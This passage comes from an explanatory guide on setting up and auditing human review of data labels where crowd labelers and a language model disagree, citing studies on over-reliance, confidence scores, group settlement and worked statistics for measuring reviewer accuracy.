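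The rule for combining labelers' votes also affects which items are disputed. Suppose two of five labelers call a comment toxic, and the AI does too. Under majority vote, the human label is "not toxic", and the comment goes to a reviewer. If the policy is to remove anything that at least two of five people find toxic, the labelers and the AI agree, and nobody reviews it. In the New York experiment, the unaided labelers had chosen 40 percent of GPT-4's labels if three votes were enough, but only 8 percent if all five had to agree. An evaluator has to say which rule produced the human label, and why that rule suits the decision, before judging whether reviewers trust the AI too much on such items.

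## Setting up and checking a review of disputed labels

Each experiment described so far tested one part of a review, often in a task other than labeling. The table lists seven steps in order, with the kind of evidence behind each step and the step's main drawback.

| Step | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect human labels before anyone sees the AI label | Tested in labeling | Labelers overlook things that a suggestion would have caught |
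| 2. Review disputed items and a sample of the rest | Tested in labeling | More items to review |
| 3. Take the reviewer's own answer first | Tested in related tasks, with mixed results | Extra work |
| 4. Hide which source gave which label | Effect of names tested in related tasks; hiding them untested | The reviewer can't use what she knows about each source |
| 5. Show the vote split and a tested confidence score | Tested in related tasks | Requires gold labels |
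| 6. Settle some disputes in groups | Tested in labeling for speed; how to choose the groups is untested | One bad decision affects many items |
| 7. Give feedback from gold items | Tested in related tasks, with mixed results | Uses up gold items |

### Labelers first, then the model

Labelers should answer before they see the AI label, because a wrong one tends to pull them toward the same mistake. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers label text with no help, with a language model's label, or with its label and explanation. According to Megagon, the company behind the study, the model's help made people more accurate when its label was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Adding an explanation didn't reduce the harm. *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation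 Assessment* (2024) also found that a language model's wrong labels misled crowdworkers judging whether statements were true. Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions didn't make labelers faster, so showing them may not save time.

Suppose seeing the AI label raises a person's accuracy by 10 percentage points on items the model gets right and lowers it by 15 points on items it gets wrong. The label then helps overall only if the model is right on more than 60 percent of the items. The model could easily be that accurate on a whole dataset but not on the disputed items.

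The argument for showing suggestions is that people working alone overlook things. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Duolingo, a language-learning company whose app gives sentences to fictional characters. Labelers mark what each sentence implies about the speaker. "My wife is smart", for example, needs an adult. The original labelers were usually right when they applied one of the nine labels, but for many labels they missed about half of the sentences that deserved it. Their usual record was probably better, because the sentences in this comparison were weighted toward disagreements with a model and were judged by rules written after the original labeling.

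Duolingo didn't show its labelers the model's output until they had answered. One trained labeler per language relabeled the chosen sentences. A senior expert then checked a random sample of these, along with selected sentences on which the labeler and a model disagreed, and made the final decision. This order is sensible, but Gao and colleagues didn't compare it with any other. Because each language had only one labeler, the expert never weighed the model against a majority of labelers.

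When a case remained doubtful, the expert kept the labeler's answer. A fixed rule like this makes decisions consistent, but it can favor the wrong source. In the earlier worked example, the AI was right on 69 percent of disputed items with a split vote, so favoring the labelers on those items would usually keep the wrong label.

### Which items to review

A language model can find many mistakes that labelers missed. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), people checked chatbots' medical answers for factual errors, section by section, and GPT-5 then checked the same sections. GPT-5 flagged 389 sections that no labeler had marked, although some sections had only one labeler. Medical experts rejected about 62 of all GPT-5's flags, so by their judgment at least 327 of those 389 sections, or 84 percent, contained an error.

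A unanimous human vote was therefore poor evidence that a section was correct. Labelers probably miss fewer mistakes in one-sentence bank messages than in long medical answers, where an error can be a single phrase in a page of accurate text. GPT-5 could not replace the labelers, though, because it missed about a quarter of the errors the experts confirmed.

Reviewing only the disputed items misses every mistake that the labelers and the AI share, so the reviewer should also see some undisputed items. Duolingo relabeled about one undisputed item for every two disputed ones, and *JEV-as-a-Judge* included control items alongside the disputed ones. A reviewer who knows some items are undisputed also has less reason to assume somebody made a mistake.

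When there isn't time to review every label, a model can help choose which ones to check. In Wang and colleagues' system, a language model labels each text and explains its label. A second model, the verifier, scores each label using 150 features of the text, the label and the explanation, and people relabel the items with the lowest scores. The verifier identified wrong labels better than a method that used only the language model's probabilities. But it selects labels that look doubtful, whether or not any person disagrees with them. If the language model confidently applies the wrong definition, the resulting labels might never be reviewed.

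### Answering first

If the reviewer gives her own answer before seeing any labels, an evaluator can tell whether the labels changed her mind. Answering beforehand may also stop her from adopting the first label she sees. The evidence comes from related tasks. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people given AI advice made better decisions if they answered before seeing it, but notes that the effect of the order isn't entirely clear.

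Cecil and Freedman had medical experts judge each section before and after reading comments from the labelers and GPT-5. The experts reported an error in 65 percent of their judgments at first, and in another 20 percent after reading the comments. Many of the comments may have pointed out real errors, but Cecil and Freedman warn that a comment can be compelling and wrong. In 12 percent of the judgments, the experts first said they would need to do research, yet after reading the comments they reported an error in all but two of those sections. Because Cecil and Freedman had recorded the first answers, they could at least see which judgments depended on the comments.

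Answering first is more work, and people may resent it. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 employees of a large company wrote replies to staff questions about subjects such as vacation and health insurance, with suggestions from a language model. On half of their tasks, one group had to write a reply before seeing the suggestion. This didn't significantly reduce the damage from wrong suggestions. Some participants complained about the extra work, and one said it was easier to edit a reply than to start from scratch.

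On the tasks without this requirement, the same group used the model's text 61 percent of the time. Another group, whose tool sometimes highlighted relevant passages, used it 42 percent of the time when the highlighting was off. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people compensated for the earlier effort by relying more on the AI later. That is plausible, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

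The experiment also had little room to show a benefit. People used the model's wrong text in only 13 percent of tasks, compared with 92 percent for its correct text, so there wasn't much over-reliance to prevent. And writing a paragraph takes far more effort than choosing a topic from a list.

People may accept an AI's answer even when they know they could do better, because working out their own takes effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models this as a choice between accepting the AI's answer and working the problem out. Suppose a reviewer would be right 70 percent of the time if she read the message, the AI is right 60 percent of the time, and each correct label earns her 10 cents. Reading the message would earn her only one more cent on average, so she may reasonably decide not to bother. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions. This has not been tested on disputed labels,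 and it would backfire if it rewarded people for overruling correct labels.

A quicker option, also untested, is to require a first answer on only a random fifth of the items. At 15 seconds each, this adds 25 minutes to a review of 500 disputes, compared with about two hours if every item needs a first answer.

### What to show about each source

In related tasks, people treated identical advice differently depending on whether it was attributed to an AI or a human. Hiding the source should remove that bias. *Peerify* (2026) describes a project that hid the names of two language models when they disagreed about claims in scientific peer reviews. A person saw both labels in random order and could reject both.

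If a reviewer doesn't know which label is the AI's, she can't use what she has learned about the AI, such as that it is good on transfers and bad on cards. It is also hard to hide the labels' sources while showing anything useful about them. A label marked "chosen by two of three" obviously came from people, and one with a neat written explanation probably came from a model.

The evaluator could avoid this by replacing the name, the vote and the confidence score with a single figure calculated from gold items of the same kind, such as "labels like this one were right 69 percent of the time". This is untested for disputed labels, but *Who Should I Trust* (2023) reports an experiment on AI advice that tested a similar idea. Methods based on estimates of how likely the person and the AI each were to be right reduced people's over-trust without causing under-trust.

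If the evaluator shows the vote and the AI's confidence separately instead, she still has to check the confidence score on disputed items, because a score that is accurate for the whole dataset can be far too high for those items.

A project can build a confidence score from its own records. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, did this for an accounting platform where a model assigns transactions to categories and bookkeepers confirm or correct its labels. Sinha and Pandey trained a second model to predict whether a bookkeeper would confirm each label, based partly on how often bookkeepers had confirmed labels for the same vendor. They calculated that if people checked only the 20 percent of transactions with the lowest scores, the platform would automatically accept 29 percent of the labels that bookkeepers had corrected, compared with 36 percent if the first model's own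 confidence determined which transactions to check.

However, a score like this predicts what bookkeepers do, which may not be correct. If they regularly approve one kind of mistake without looking, that mistake will score as safe.

### Settling disputes in groups

Labeling items in groups increased accuracy per unit of time in IBM's experiment, but one wrong decision can mislabel a whole group. The safest groups are probably those where one unclear definition caused all the disputes. At Duolingo, some labelers had inferred a speaker's gender from their partner's gender, and the new rules prohibited this unless the text supported it. A rule like that settles every sentence of the same type. The old and new labels for "male" and "female" matched almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian but little better than chance in English and Chinese, so the rules changed many labels in those two languages.

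If no definition settles a group, the evaluator can check a random sample before accepting one source's labels for the rest. If that source is right on all of 29 randomly chosen disputes from a large group, the evaluator can be about 95 percent confident that it is right on at least 90 percent of the group. To be equally confident that it is right on at least 95 percent, the evaluator needs a sample of 59 with no mistakes. (Both 0.9²⁹ and 0.95⁵⁹ are just under 0.05.) Checking 59 disputes instead of the whole group would save a lot of work if the group has 600, but almost none if it has 60. The statistics are standard, but how well reviewers would form such groups is untested.

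### Feedback and the choice of reviewers

An evaluator can give reviewers feedback by mixing gold items into their work and reporting their results for each kind of item. "You usually follow the AI on cards, where it is usually wrong" is more useful than "you got 70 percent right". In the related experiments described earlier, though, feedback didn't always teach people when to trust a model. Once a reviewer has seen the answer to a gold item, the evaluator can't use it to audit her, so a project needs separate gold items for feedback and for audits.

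The gold labels need checking too. When two of Cecil and Freedman's medical experts judged the same section, they agreed 81 percent of the time, and pairs of professional fact-checkers agreed only 67 percent of the time. So at least two experts should judge each gold item, without seeing either disputed label.

Quick, decisive and experienced reviewers are not necessarily the best choice. Sinha and Pandey tested whether such traits predict good work, using 541,621 decisions by 483 of the platform's reviewers over six months. They counted a correction as right if no other reviewer later overturned it. They also scored how each reviewer worked with each client, giving credit for deciding fairly quickly, seldom revising decisions and behaving consistently. When the score was high, 69 percent of corrections survived, compared with 99 percent when it was low. Survival barely changed with a reviewer's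 time on the job.

Sinha and Pandey's most striking comparison is weaker than it looks. Among reviewers who seldom revised their decisions, corrections by an "expert" group survived 99.2 percent of the time, and those by an "overconfident" group only 5.2 percent. But they defined the groups by survival, so a gap was inevitable. They also report that at least 98.5 percent of corrections survived, whatever the reviewer's length of service. If those figures cover the same corrections, the overconfident group made at most about 2 percent of them, so a few overturned corrections could be enough to put a reviewer in that group.

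Survival is also an easy standard to meet, because a correction that nobody looks at again survives. A reviewer who approves every AI label makes no corrections for anyone to overturn, so this measure can't detect blind acceptance. The study is a good reason not to choose reviewers by their speed, confidence or seniority, but it doesn't establish a better method. Testing candidates on disputed items that have gold labels would measure the relevant skill directly. Sinha and Pandey suggest that regular feedback might improve people's judgment where experience had not, but they didn't test this.

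### Auditing the decisions

Suppose that a reviewer decides 100 randomly chosen gold disputed items and gets 70 right. The 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) = 0.09

or about 9 points either way, so her accuracy on all such disputes could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 79 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. With 400, it is about 4.5 points.

Small differences between reviewers therefore mean little. If a second reviewer gets 76 of the same 100 items right, the evaluator should look at the items that only one of them got right. Suppose there are 20, of which the second reviewer got 13 and the first got 7. Tossing a coin 20 times would give a split at least that uneven about 26 percent of the time. Comparing more reviewers makes the problem worse. If ten reviewers are each right 70 percent of the time and each decides a different 100 items, the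 best will typically score about 14 points higher than the worst by luck alone.

Comparing a reviewer with a simple rule is often more useful. The table uses the worked example, in which 68 percent of disputes had a split vote and 32 percent had a unanimous one.

| What the reviewer does | Right on split votes | Right on unanimous votes | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the AI label | 69% | 12% | 51% |
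| Always picks the majority label | 31% | 88% | 49% |
| Picks the AI on split votes, the majority on unanimous ones | 69% | 88% | 75% |

The rule in the last row gets 75 percent right without anyone reading a message. A reviewer who gets 70 out of 100 right may be adding nothing, though 100 items are too few to be sure.

The table also shows why an audit must include both split and unanimous votes. With only split votes, someone who always picked the AI label would score as well as someone who followed the rule. With only unanimous votes, someone who always picked the majority label would also match the rule-follower's score.

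A random sample of 100 would include only about 32 unanimous votes, which gives a margin of error of about 16 points for a reviewer who is right on 70 percent of them. Choosing 50 split votes and 50 unanimous ones reduces this to about 13 points, but the evaluator then has to weight the results by how common each kind is. A reviewer who gets 35 of the 50 split votes and 40 of the 50 unanimous ones right has an overall accuracy of 0.68 × 70 + 0.32 × 80 = 73 percent, compared with 75 percent if the results are left unweighted.

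A reviewer who blindly accepts the AI's labels will side with it on nearly every item, whether the vote was split or unanimous and whether the AI was right or wrong. A reviewer who blindly accepts the majority's labels will almost never side with the AI. As with the two reviewers compared earlier, a reviewer can follow the AI at a rate that matches its accuracy and still have poor judgment.

A reviewer who follows the rule in the table without reading the messages is harder to catch, because her score is respectable. But she will get every exception wrong, such as a split vote where the majority was right or a unanimous vote where all three labelers were wrong. In this example, about 25 of every 100 disputes are exceptions, and a reviewer who reads the messages should get some of them right. A careful reviewer should also sometimes write in a third label when both sources are wrong, although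 people do this less often when it takes more work.

First answers help here too, because a reviewer who repeatedly changes correct first answers to match the AI is probably following it blindly. The evaluator can also include a few easy items that the AI clearly got wrong and a few that the majority clearly got wrong. A reviewer who accepts several of these wrong labels is probably not reading the messages.
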